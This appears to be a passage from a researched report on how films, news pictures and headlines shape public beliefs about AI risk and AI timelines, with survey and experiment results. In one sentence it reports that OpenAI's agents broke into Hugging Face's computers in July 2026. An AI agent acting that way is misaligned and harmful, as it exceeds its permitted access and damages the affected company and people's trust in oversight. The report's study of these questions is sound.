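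The picture is most misleading about probability. Barnes argues that even a 1% chance of an AI takeover would be too great a risk to take for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner. The reporter also quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts think human extinction is plausible and others think it is implausible. A photograph of a skull can't show a 1% chance or a disagreement among experts. A reader who sees only the photograph and the headline below it, which contains the words "You should freak out", learns what some researchers fear but not how likely they think it is.

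### Complaints from opposite sides

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in December 2023 that when the company started, "every article about us used the same Terminator photo" (Reason, 2024). The magazine doesn't name the occasion, but it may have been on 11 December in Atlanta, when John Hope Bryant, founder of the non-profit Operation HOPE, interviewed him. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod* (Pringle, 2023) reports that Altman said in Atlanta that people were anxious about AI and needed a person to project their anxiety onto.

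Altman also talked about films that day. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Defends AI Thrust Days After Retaking OpenAI’s Helm* (2023) describes his long fascination with fictional rogue AIs like the Terminator. In AIPressRoom's *Sam Altman Says He’s Fascinated With the Terminator*, he says people need little imagination to see how AI could go wrong, "because we grew up with that in the media". His remark is a good reason to count the robot pictures, but it is poor evidence of how common they were because he sells AI products and was recalling coverage that annoyed him.

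Yudkowsky, who thinks the public should worry far more than it does, made the same complaint in a 2018 interview quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. He objected that the image suggests a machine that spontaneously comes to hate people, whereas he worries about a machine that harms people while pursuing some other goal.

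skluug replies that this is what happens in the films, where Skynet attacks to protect itself and not out of hatred. The time travel is absurd, skluug concedes, and Skynet is not especially clever, but a speaker who denies any resemblance and then describes machines killing everyone will confuse the audience. The essay also recalls that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for tracking asteroids. A comet had recently hit Jupiter, though, so nobody can say how much the films contributed.

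Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, objects to references to the Terminator for a different reason. Nadibaidze reports that he thinks they make these weapons look like a future problem, when armed forces are already developing and using them. If he is right, robot pictures could make people expect AI to arrive later than it will.

Better Images of AI, a London non-profit that offers newsrooms alternative pictures, thinks science-fiction images hide the effects AI already has. It also warns that pictures likening machine intelligence to human intelligence "set unrealistic expectations", which could make people expect too much too soon. Both could happen to the same reader, who might expect a thinking robot within ten years but not suspect that software had rejected her last job application.

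### Counting the robots

These critics assume that robots dominate the pictures in AI news. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues checked this in six German newspapers and magazines: *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Welt*, *taz*, *Der Spiegel* and *Die Zeit*. They searched for articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle and kept the illustrated ones. The search covered 2019, which the German government had named a science year for AI, and the twelve months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

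Three trained coders recorded the objects in each of the 818 images. A picture of a woman beside a robot counted as two objects, one human and one robot, so the percentages below are shares of objects, not pictures.

| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the images | 219 | 1,009 |
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
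| Computers | 9% | 13% |

Most of the humans were people in the story, such as scientists, managers and artists. The coders found 67 robots in the later period, so at most 67 of the 668 images, or about one in ten, contained one. For 2019, the maximum is just under one in four. The team suggests that ChatGPT changed how journalists imagine AI, from a humanlike machine to an everyday computer program. Journalists could now also show ChatGPT itself, which was as common as computer chips among the computer-related objects in the later period.

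Robots made up a smaller share of the six outlets' AI coverage in 2023 than in 2019, but the number of robot pictures rose from about 35 to 67 because the outlets published many more articles about AI. The share of these robots that were humanoid rose from 80% to 97%, so the number of humanoid robots more than doubled.

The team also asked whether the robots suited the articles, and found no striking mismatch. Robots made up only 8% of the objects pictured in articles about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, compared with 30% for reinforcement learning, a reward-based training method common in robotics. But there were far more articles about generative AI, so these percentages amount to 37 robots with generative AI in the later period and 3 with reinforcement learning. About half of all the robots therefore illustrated a technology that usually has no body. Critics are right about many of these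 pictures, although most stories about chatbots had no robot picture.

The news coverage raised the risks of AI more often even as robot pictures became less common. The share of images that the coders judged to raise these risks, when viewed with the caption and the article's headline and introduction, rose from 26% to 39%.

The German figures cover only the print editions of six respected publications up to October 2023, not tabloids, television or other countries. The coders recorded which objects appeared in the pictures, but not whether a robot looked friendly or menacing. In a preprint of the study, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues write that a content analysis can't show how pictures affect readers.

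A smaller study had similar results. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe a 2019 conference paper by Kong, who found people in 72% of the AI pictures in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. Pictures of AI itself usually showed a humanoid robot. Critics and content analysts may form such different impressions because critics look only at pictures meant to represent AI, which are mainly of robots, while content analysts count every picture in AI stories, and those mainly show people.

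Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to sort pictures from AItopics, a website that gathers news about AI. ResNet50, a neural network trained to recognise images, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second program used those numbers to put similar pictures together in ten groups. The researchers examined the groups and described three ways of presenting AI. Some pictures make AI look familiar by showing lifelike machines and everyday products. Others show humans and machines side by side, as friends or rivals. A third kind uses strong colours and symbols to stir emotion.

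Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that this study found robots were the most common type of image and became even more common between 2015 and 2019. They also criticise it for not naming all the news outlets or explaining the automated coding in detail, which makes its data hard to judge. The study's method may explain part of the difference from the German results. Robots with white faces and blue backgrounds look alike and could form one large group, while photographs of people in offices, laboratories and concert halls might be split among several. The two studies also overlap only in 2019, so the German decline after ChatGPT doesn't contradict a rise before it.

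### The tone of the words

Many people who dislike the pictures also believe that the articles beneath them are hostile to AI. *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020), published in *OMICS: A Journal of Integrative Biology*, uses the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative news, and especially Terminator imagery, is to blame for public concern about AI, not for the public's fear of robots itself. The concern is that scientists who hold this belief may give up on talking to journalists and the public before they have tried.

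Garvey and Maskal tested the claim that the news is biased against AI, using coverage from 1956 to 2018. They used a Google program that estimates how positive or negative a text's language is, and found no support for the claim.

The result covers only the text of articles, so a cheerful article about medical scans would get the same score if an editor put a Terminator skull above it. The score also doesn't measure whether predicted dates are realistic. "AI will do all our office work by 2025 and free us to enjoy life" is cheerful, but its forecast is far too early. The data end four years before ChatGPT was released.

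Other studies of the text mostly find a positive tone. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, mainly British, and judged 78 of them positive, 8 balanced and 4 negative. Health coverage is likely to be more hopeful than other AI coverage because it includes stories about advances such as earlier diagnosis. But Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a review of 30 studies of AI coverage in general, which also found largely positive evaluations. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute in Oxford, accepts that some articles use stills from the Terminator films and dwell on killer robots, but he thinks a bigger problem is that reporters repeat what companies tell them.

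He cites a 2018 study of the British press in which nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. The researchers thought the coverage encouraged readers to expect something close to AGI, a set of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem".

This matters more for timelines than the average tone does. A person who reads about a new product every week, but seldom about one that failed or arrived late, could come to expect AGI soon without having seen *The Terminator*. If so, a newspaper that replaced its robot pictures with photographs of smiling executives might lead readers to expect AGI even sooner. None of these content analyses tested that, because none asked readers when they expected AGI.

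In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) argue instead that news spreads fear of AI. They analysed nearly 70,000 recent headlines and relied on earlier work suggesting that frightening news can strongly affect the public even when there is little of it. Both sides could be right about the coverage. If 95 headlines out of 100 are hopeful, the average is positive, but readers may remember the other five. But to show that fear had spread, the researchers would have to measure it in readers as well as in headlines.

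Negative coverage of AI is not always about rogue machines. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles from liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning outlets. The liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI, mainly because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd, which had made people more alert to such biases. A study like this would count an article about a biased hiring program as negative even if the robot picture above it were replaced.

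### What the reformers would print instead

Better Images of AI commissions artists to give editors an alternative to stock robot pictures. Anyone can use the artists' pictures for free, which removes one of the advantages of the stock robot. The organisation also publishes a guide with dos and don'ts. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, the clichés it complains about include humanoid robots, brains full of circuitry, Terminators and robot hands reaching out like Adam's in Michelangelo's fresco. The organisation objects that sentient-looking robots "mask the accountability of the humans actually developing the technology" and suggest robots where there are none.

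In a post inspired by the organisation's work, Nadibaidze says she would like military stories to include pictures of the people behind AI systems and of the soldiers and civilians who might suffer from their use. She also wants pictures that convey how messy, repetitive and statistical AI is. Pictures of people are easier for an editor to provide. A photograph of a soldier at a screen makes sense at a glance, though it might also illustrate many other army activities. A picture of a messy statistical process needs a caption, which a reader scrolling past on a phone may not read.

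AI Myths, a project by Daniel Leufer of the Belgian university KU Leuven, aims to debunk mistaken beliefs about AI and change the stories people tell about it. It argues that pictures of shiny humanoid robots mislead people about what AI is and reinforce harmful stereotypes. The project gives journalists reasons not to use a robot, but a free picture to use instead would probably be more helpful to someone with only ten minutes to find one.

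Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues advise journalists to choose pictures related to the subject, for example by not illustrating language models with robots. They also suggest thinking about what a picture implies, and contrast a threatening robot with a neutral screenshot of ChatGPT. But they doubt that every journalist wants to depict AI accurately. A screenshot would not satisfy an editor who chose the skull because it was dramatic.

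Words can also put a robot into a story. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues quote Meinecke and Voss, who noticed that the press calls law firms' research software a "robot lawyer" and investment software a "robot adviser". A plainer headline would say that a law firm has bought a program to search old cases.

The label "robot lawyer" can also mislead readers about timelines, because it names an occupation while the program does one of a lawyer's tasks. The expert surveys found that the difference between tasks and occupations could move a forecast by decades. *The AI doctor will see you now*, an analysis of news coverage of AI, gives an example from *The Guardian* in 2012. David Levy, an expert on chess programs, said that computers could already do better than doctors in some areas of diagnosis. He then asked whether people would prefer a human doctor who was right 80% of the time or a "computer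 doctor" who was right 95% of the time. A hurried reader could have concluded that computers could already do a doctor's whole job.

The remedies work best when the story is about AI as it is now. An editor can illustrate a report on welfare software with a claimant or a caseworker instead of a robot and lose nothing. The Irish Times story is harder to illustrate, because a photograph of Commission officials, or of a METR researcher timing a programmer, would be accurate about the contracts but wouldn't show the loss of control that the contracts are meant to guard against. Writers can also refer to the film in the text, whatever picture the editor chooses. After OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Kellman and Bahr (2026) began their report for the Associated Press with "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us."

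It is still unclear whether the new pictures work. Neither Nadibaidze nor Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report measuring the pictures' effect on readers' beliefs or newsrooms' habits. The fall in the share of robot pictures in the German press can't settle the question, because ChatGPT arrived at the start of the second period and Better Images of AI published its guide only in 2023. To measure an effect on newsrooms, researchers would have to compare outlets that adopted the guidance with similar outlets that did not, before and after the change. To measure an effect on readers, they could randomly assign people to see the same article with the skull, a photograph of officials or no picture. They should then ask about AI timelines as well as fear, because Russell's objection implies that the skull makes AI seem further away, while the usual complaint about the films implies that it makes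 AI seem closer.

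## What films and alarming stories do to beliefs about AI

Researchers have already run part of that experiment, using a picture of a Terminator, but they asked people whether they supported AI, not when they expected it. Others have compared frequent viewers of science fiction with people who rarely watch it, or have shown people headlines about human extinction. The results are mixed, but writers on AI often take the influence of films for granted. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says the Terminator series has helped to shape public perceptions of AI for almost forty years, but cites no survey of the public. The implications of the surveys and experiments for timelines depend on how a story could change the date people expect.

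### From a story to a date

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium's stories makes people see the world as those stories show it. George Gerbner developed it for television as a whole. Later researchers applied it to single genres, as Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. If the theory is right, heavy and light viewers should see the world differently, and the difference should grow over years.

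Cultivation theory predicts that films make people expect AI too soon only if most of the films they watch are set in the near future. *2001: A Space Odyssey* has a murderous computer in 2001, and *Terminator 2* has Skynet in 1997. Someone raised on those two films might think advanced AI was overdue. *Star Trek* puts its android, Data, in the twenty-fourth century, so a devoted fan might expect AI very late.

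A framing effect occurs when different wording or pictures change people's answers even though the facts are the same. Two frames are common in writing about new technology. The "social progress" frame presents the technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that could escape control and end in disaster. A single sentence can produce a framing effect, and an opposing frame may cancel it.

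The Pandora's box frame describes how AI might turn out, not when it will arrive, so it would change expected dates only if readers took "out of control" to mean "soon". But wording can change the dates people give. In the expert surveys, questions about tasks and questions about occupations produced different dates.

People tend to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, and vivid examples do. This tendency is called availability. Suppose a woman gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050. If watching a film leads her to add ten points to each figure, her median forecast moves from 2050 to 2040, even though she has learned nothing about when AI will arrive. The effect should be largest for the event shown in the film, so *The Terminator* should raise her estimate of the chance of a robot uprising more than her estimate for software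 that runs a payroll.

Films could also have the opposite effect, because someone who thinks of AI as fiction may expect it late or never. Reynolds quotes John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, who told Congress that for people who had not used military AI, "it's science fiction", and that nobody believed in it yet.

### What comes to mind first

Availability depends on which examples people recall. In March 2020, Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Robots came up in 554 answers, or 29%. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. Amazon's Alexa came up 45 times, and another 56 people mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by machines.

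People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, and the odds rose by about a third with each step up a four-step scale from rarely watching to watching nearly every day. But frequent viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous. Films seem to have given them examples of AI without making danger their first thought.

Frequent mentions of robots are hard to interpret, since a person who says "robot" may be thinking of a film, a vacuum cleaner or a car factory. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a British survey in which 25% of people thought AI meant robots, while 42% could give a plausible definition of it. Such a survey can show that a belief is common, but not where people got it.

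American students gave much darker answers in *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. Most of them mentioned a threat to humanity, and some named Skynet or the Terminator films. However, they had just read an article about AI and answered questions about how worried and afraid it made them, which probably brought threats to mind. The students could easily picture a takeover, but they did not say that it was near. One wrote that machines "may take over the world someday", and others wrote "one day" or "in the future".

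### Frequent viewers and everyone else

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that entertainment persuades people that machines could seize power. In its survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, 228 people, or 19%, chose "take over the world" when asked what AI can do. People who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were no more likely to choose it than those who didn't.

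That result is only weak evidence against cultivation, because naming films as a source is a rough measure of how many films a person has watched. People who named entertainment were also more likely to say that AI could replace human jobs (odds 1.39 times as high), but so were people who named the news (1.45 times as high). This belief is therefore not limited to film audiences.

Nader and colleagues found that 24% (108 of 455) of people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% (33 of 175) of those who thought it did not. They report a p-value of 0.005 for this difference, which would mean chance alone would rarely produce one this large. But a standard chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence of a link. The published value may come from a comparison that also included people with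 no opinion about realism.

The difference over jobs was larger, and it does hold up in the same test. Of those who found the portrayals realistic, 54% thought AI could replace human jobs, compared with 69% of those who found them unrealistic. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future. People who trusted films were thus less likely to believe in gradual automation, and perhaps slightly more likely to believe in a sudden takeover.

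None of this shows that films changed anyone's mind. A person who already thinks that machines could seize power will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic, so the belief may come first. An interest in technology might also lead someone to watch science fiction and, separately, to form strong opinions about AI. And viewers do not accept everything they see. In the same survey, 57% called the AI in the television series *Black Mirror* realistic, but only 35% said so of the Terminator films, and 49% called those unrealistic.

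Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020 and measured how far their support for AI had changed since March. Interviewing the same people twice makes it easier to tell whether media habits or attitudes came first. The scale ran from 0 to 4 and combined support for developing AI, support for funding it and opposition to banning it. Each step up in science-fiction viewing was associated with a change of only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Technology news had a clearer link, with support rising by about 0.3 points more among people who followed it nearly every day than among those who rarely did.

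The link between viewing and support did seem to depend on people's other habits. It was more positive among people who followed technology news, and more negative among those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news and conversation may affect what viewers take from a film. Including these combinations raised the share of variation in support that their statistical model explained by less than one percentage point.

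Six months is short for a process that is supposed to take years. But if years of viewing had already shaped opinions of AI, frequent viewers should have differed from other people at the first interview. The two groups hardly differed in their support for AI.

Films could still affect beliefs about AI in a way that comparing people who watch science fiction with people who don't would miss. Nearly everyone has some idea of what a Terminator is, including people who never watch science fiction. If the story has influenced both groups equally, their beliefs will look the same. To measure that influence, researchers would need people who had never come across the story, and there may be few of them in the United States.

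A later survey did find a link between watching science fiction and both support for AI art and concern about it. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) asked 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. On five-point scales, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art than people who rarely watched it. They also scored 0.21 points higher on the belief that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

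Brewer and colleagues point out that science fiction has helpful machines as well as menacing ones, so it could encourage both support and fear. A genre that only frightened its audience would probably not raise support. Frequent viewers also held stronger opinions of either kind, which could just reflect a greater interest in the subject. The survey took account of how closely people followed technology news, but that covers only part of such an interest. Brewer and colleagues warn against inferring causation from these figures. Hollywood had not yet made a well-known film about an image generator, so viewers would have had to carry over their opinions from films about other kinds of AI.

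### A Terminator picture, with and without a warning

An experiment avoids the question of whether the films or the beliefs came first. If researchers randomly assign who sees a picture of a Terminator, science-fiction fans and technology enthusiasts are spread roughly evenly across the groups, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the picture.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, built such an experiment into the March 2020 survey. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. Some then read a hopeful sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Some read an alarming sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Others read both sentences or neither.

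Participants were also randomly split into four groups by picture. One group saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, and another saw two friendly-looking personal robots. A third saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. The fourth saw no pictures. Combined with the four versions of the text, this made 16 combinations, each with about 120 people.

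On the scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one. The difference is small, about a sixth of the usual spread in people's answers. Neither group differed reliably from people who read no extra sentence, whose average was 2.50. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves.

The pictures did have a small effect when combined with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the alarming sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Echo and Siri with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture unless it comes with a sentence that has the same message. If so, the skull above the Irish Times story may have had some effect because the article quoted warnings about human extinction,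 and it would probably have had less above a cheerful report on medical scans.

Longer texts do not necessarily have larger effects. Obozintsev gave her students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who showed signs of depression. A third described both, and the fourth described neither. She then measured the students' emotions, views on safety and agreement with statements about AI.

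The only clear effect came from combining benefits and dangers. Students who read about both were the most hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggests that readers who already worry about AI may trust an article more if it acknowledges their worries. But the result could easily be luck. She ran more than thirty statistical tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would come out positive even if the articles had no effect. Only 176 students took part, and she did not check whether they had read the article. The dangerous version was about privacy and prejudice, so the study could not show how a story about a machine uprising affects readers.

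Brewer and colleagues also ran an experiment with real tweets in their survey on image generators. A tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about AI pictures lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with seeing no tweet. A tweet from the founder of an AI company, who called AI art "real art", raised it by 0.23. A tweet that gave both sides of a dispute over an art prize made no clear difference, as framing theory predicts.

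The artist's tweet lowered support more among people who watched more science fiction. This suggests that films may also make people more responsive to a warning they hear later, but the evidence is a single result. Brewer and colleagues looked at whether the effects of four tweets on two outcomes differed by news habits, science-fiction viewing and political ideology, and this was the only difference they reported for science-fiction viewing.

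All three experiments measured responses shortly after people saw one short text, picture or tweet. They cannot show how long an effect lasts, or what happens when someone sees the same message for years. A film also holds a viewer's attention for two hours, much longer than a logo does, so films could have larger effects than these experiments measured. The experiments do suggest that a single stock picture in a news story has little influence.

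### Headlines about extinction

Some critics object to alarming stories because they might distract from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Reynolds quotes the AI ethicist Giada Pistilli making a similar complaint about science-fiction scenarios. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts on AI and stories about it also worried that talk of superintelligence could distract the public from more pressing issues. These are opinions, but researchers can test whether such stories distract people.

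The largest test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they recruited 10,800 people through the online research platform Prolific for three experiments, and each person took part in only one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

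In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, with the opening lines of each story. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

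In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be. In the second experiment, they instead asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

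The table shows how the answers of people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
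| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
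| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

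A result close to zero limits how large an effect could be, but does not prove there was none. Based on the published figures for the third experiment, ratings of the impact and likelihood of present harms are each unlikely to have fallen by more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

People also began with different levels of concern about present and future risks. In the third experiment, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

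Her word "automatically" is well chosen, because people can still distract each other in ways that a survey of readers doesn't capture. A person can worry about two things at once, but ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. *Big bang, low bar* notes that talk of existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. To find out whether it displaced other subjects there, researchers would need to examine officials' diaries and budgets. Hoes and Gilardi's results answer critics who worry about distracting the public, but not those who worry about distracting governments.

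The results also concern news headlines, not films. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come from reading any bad news about AI. The first experiment gives this idea some support, because its extinction headlines also raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause present harms.

### Within ten years, in a lifetime, someday

Neither these experiments nor the surveys by Nader and colleagues and by Brewer and colleagues recorded when people expected advanced AI. They measured fear, support and beliefs about what AI can do, any of which can change while an expected date stays the same.

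Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring a change in timelines with their question about the next ten years. Suppose a participant gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving in that time and, if it does arrive, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the ten years. She should then put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. A headline could double her answer to 4% by persuading her either that AI will probably come sooner, which would raise the first figure to 40%, or that AI is more dangerous, which would raise the second to 20%. Her timeline would have changed only in the first case. Hoes and Gilardi report how the extinction headlines affected participants' estimates of the ten-year likelihood of present harms, but they give no such figure for catastrophe in the main text.

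Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked how likely AI was to have an impact within people's own lifetimes. A student who might live another sixty years and her grandmother who might live another ten could answer differently even if they expected the impact in the same year. Obozintsev asked her students whether machines would "someday" be capable of replicating human thinking. Most tended to agree, and the articles made no difference to their answers. But people could give the same answer whether they expected this in 2030 or 2300.

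This research therefore does not test the claim that films make the public expect AI too soon, and its results give the claim little indirect support. Getting information from entertainment was not associated with believing that AI could take over the world, and a picture of a Terminator did not by itself change support for AI. Films might change when people expect AI without changing whether they fear it, but then the usual evidence about fear would be irrelevant to the claim.

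To test a film's effect directly, researchers would have to ask every group about the same event in the same words, because switching from tasks to occupations could easily hide the effect. It would also help to ask about a takeover and the automation of ordinary work separately, since the availability heuristic implies that *The Terminator* would change forecasts of a takeover more than forecasts of automation.

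## When the public expects advanced AI

Researchers have asked the public in several surveys when they expect advanced AI. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the definition that respondents read. HLMI would exist when machines could do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each task. The definition excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for humans, such as jury service.

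| By | Lowest quarter of answers: at most | Median answer | Highest quarter of answers: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

The typical respondent thus thought HLMI was slightly more likely than not to arrive within ten years. The 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering were nearly as optimistic about 2028 (median 50%) but more doubtful about 2068 (median 73%).

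AI researchers gave far later dates. In the 2016 expert survey, their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2061. GovAI processed the public's answers the same way and got 2026, 35 years earlier.

### How three percentages become one year

As in the expert surveys, a computer fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the answers. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%, so nobody in the survey had to name a year.

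In a hypothetical 2018 survey, the only two respondents, a nurse and a carpenter, give figures for 2028, 2038 and 2068 that happen to lie exactly on gamma curves. A computer then calculates the figures for 2031 from those curves.

| By | Nurse | Carpenter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 75% | 13% | 44% |
| 2031 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 2038 | 94% | 24% | 59% |
| 2068 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |

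The nurse's curve reaches 50% in 2023 and the carpenter's in 2068. The midpoint is 2045, but the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2031. Once the nurse is nearly certain, her forecast contributes almost 50 percentage points to the average, so the carpenter's has to add very little to reach 50%. The method can therefore give a date much closer to the early forecasts than to the late ones.

The choice between average and median doesn't explain the public's early date. Both were 54% for 2028, so both reach 50% before then.

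The choice of method matters more for the experts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 expert survey. He points out that a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but often misses the third. One researcher gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors hardly change the group's date. But when Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, took the median of the curves instead of the average, and used more flexible curves, the date for a 50% chance became 2073, compared with 2047 in the original analysis of the question about tasks.

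He has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, and he would rather not publish a single year. He prefers to say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. A journalist who compares the public with "the experts" has to choose between these figures, and the choice can change the gap by decades.

### Whose intelligence counts as human level

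The survey of the public also defined advanced AI less strictly than the survey of researchers did. Zhang and Dafoe asked when machines would be able to do almost all tasks better than the median human, whereas the expert survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

GovAI doubts that differing definitions explain the gap, partly because it considers 35 years too large a difference for them to produce. But the researchers' dates moved by about half a century or more when the question was about occupations instead of tasks, so wording can produce a gap that large.

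Its other reason is a pilot survey from July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Respondents gave median chances of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067, again expecting advanced AI much sooner than the experts did. GovAI says the pilot used the experts' definition, but the question it prints is about systems with "the intelligence of an average human being". People therefore gave early dates for another easy target, and the pilot doesn't show what they would have said about machines that beat everyone at everything.

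Toby Walsh's survey is better evidence that the public expects advanced AI sooner than experts do. According to GovAI, the median AI expert in the survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2061, while the median non-expert said 2039. The gap was 22 years even though Walsh set a low bar for HLMI. However, his non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, and people who read about AI and answer a survey on it may expect more from the technology than the general public does.

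People may also not apply the definition they have just read. The full report, GovAI (2019), found that Americans did not expect labour market disruption to increase over time. That is odd alongside a predicted 54% chance that machines will outdo the median person at almost every kind of work by 2028. Some respondents may have thought employers would be slow to use such machines. Others may have pictured something like a very good voice assistant when they read "high-level machine intelligence".

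People express more doubt when asked about particular tasks. The polling company YouGov asked Americans whether AI would outperform human professionals at each of 30 tasks in the next decade. Translation ranked highest, with 55% expecting AI to do better. This figure is a share of people, whereas GovAI's 54% is the probability a typical person gave, and a professional translator is harder to beat than the median human. Still, if the public really expected machines to master nearly all work within ten years, more people should have expected AI to outperform translators.

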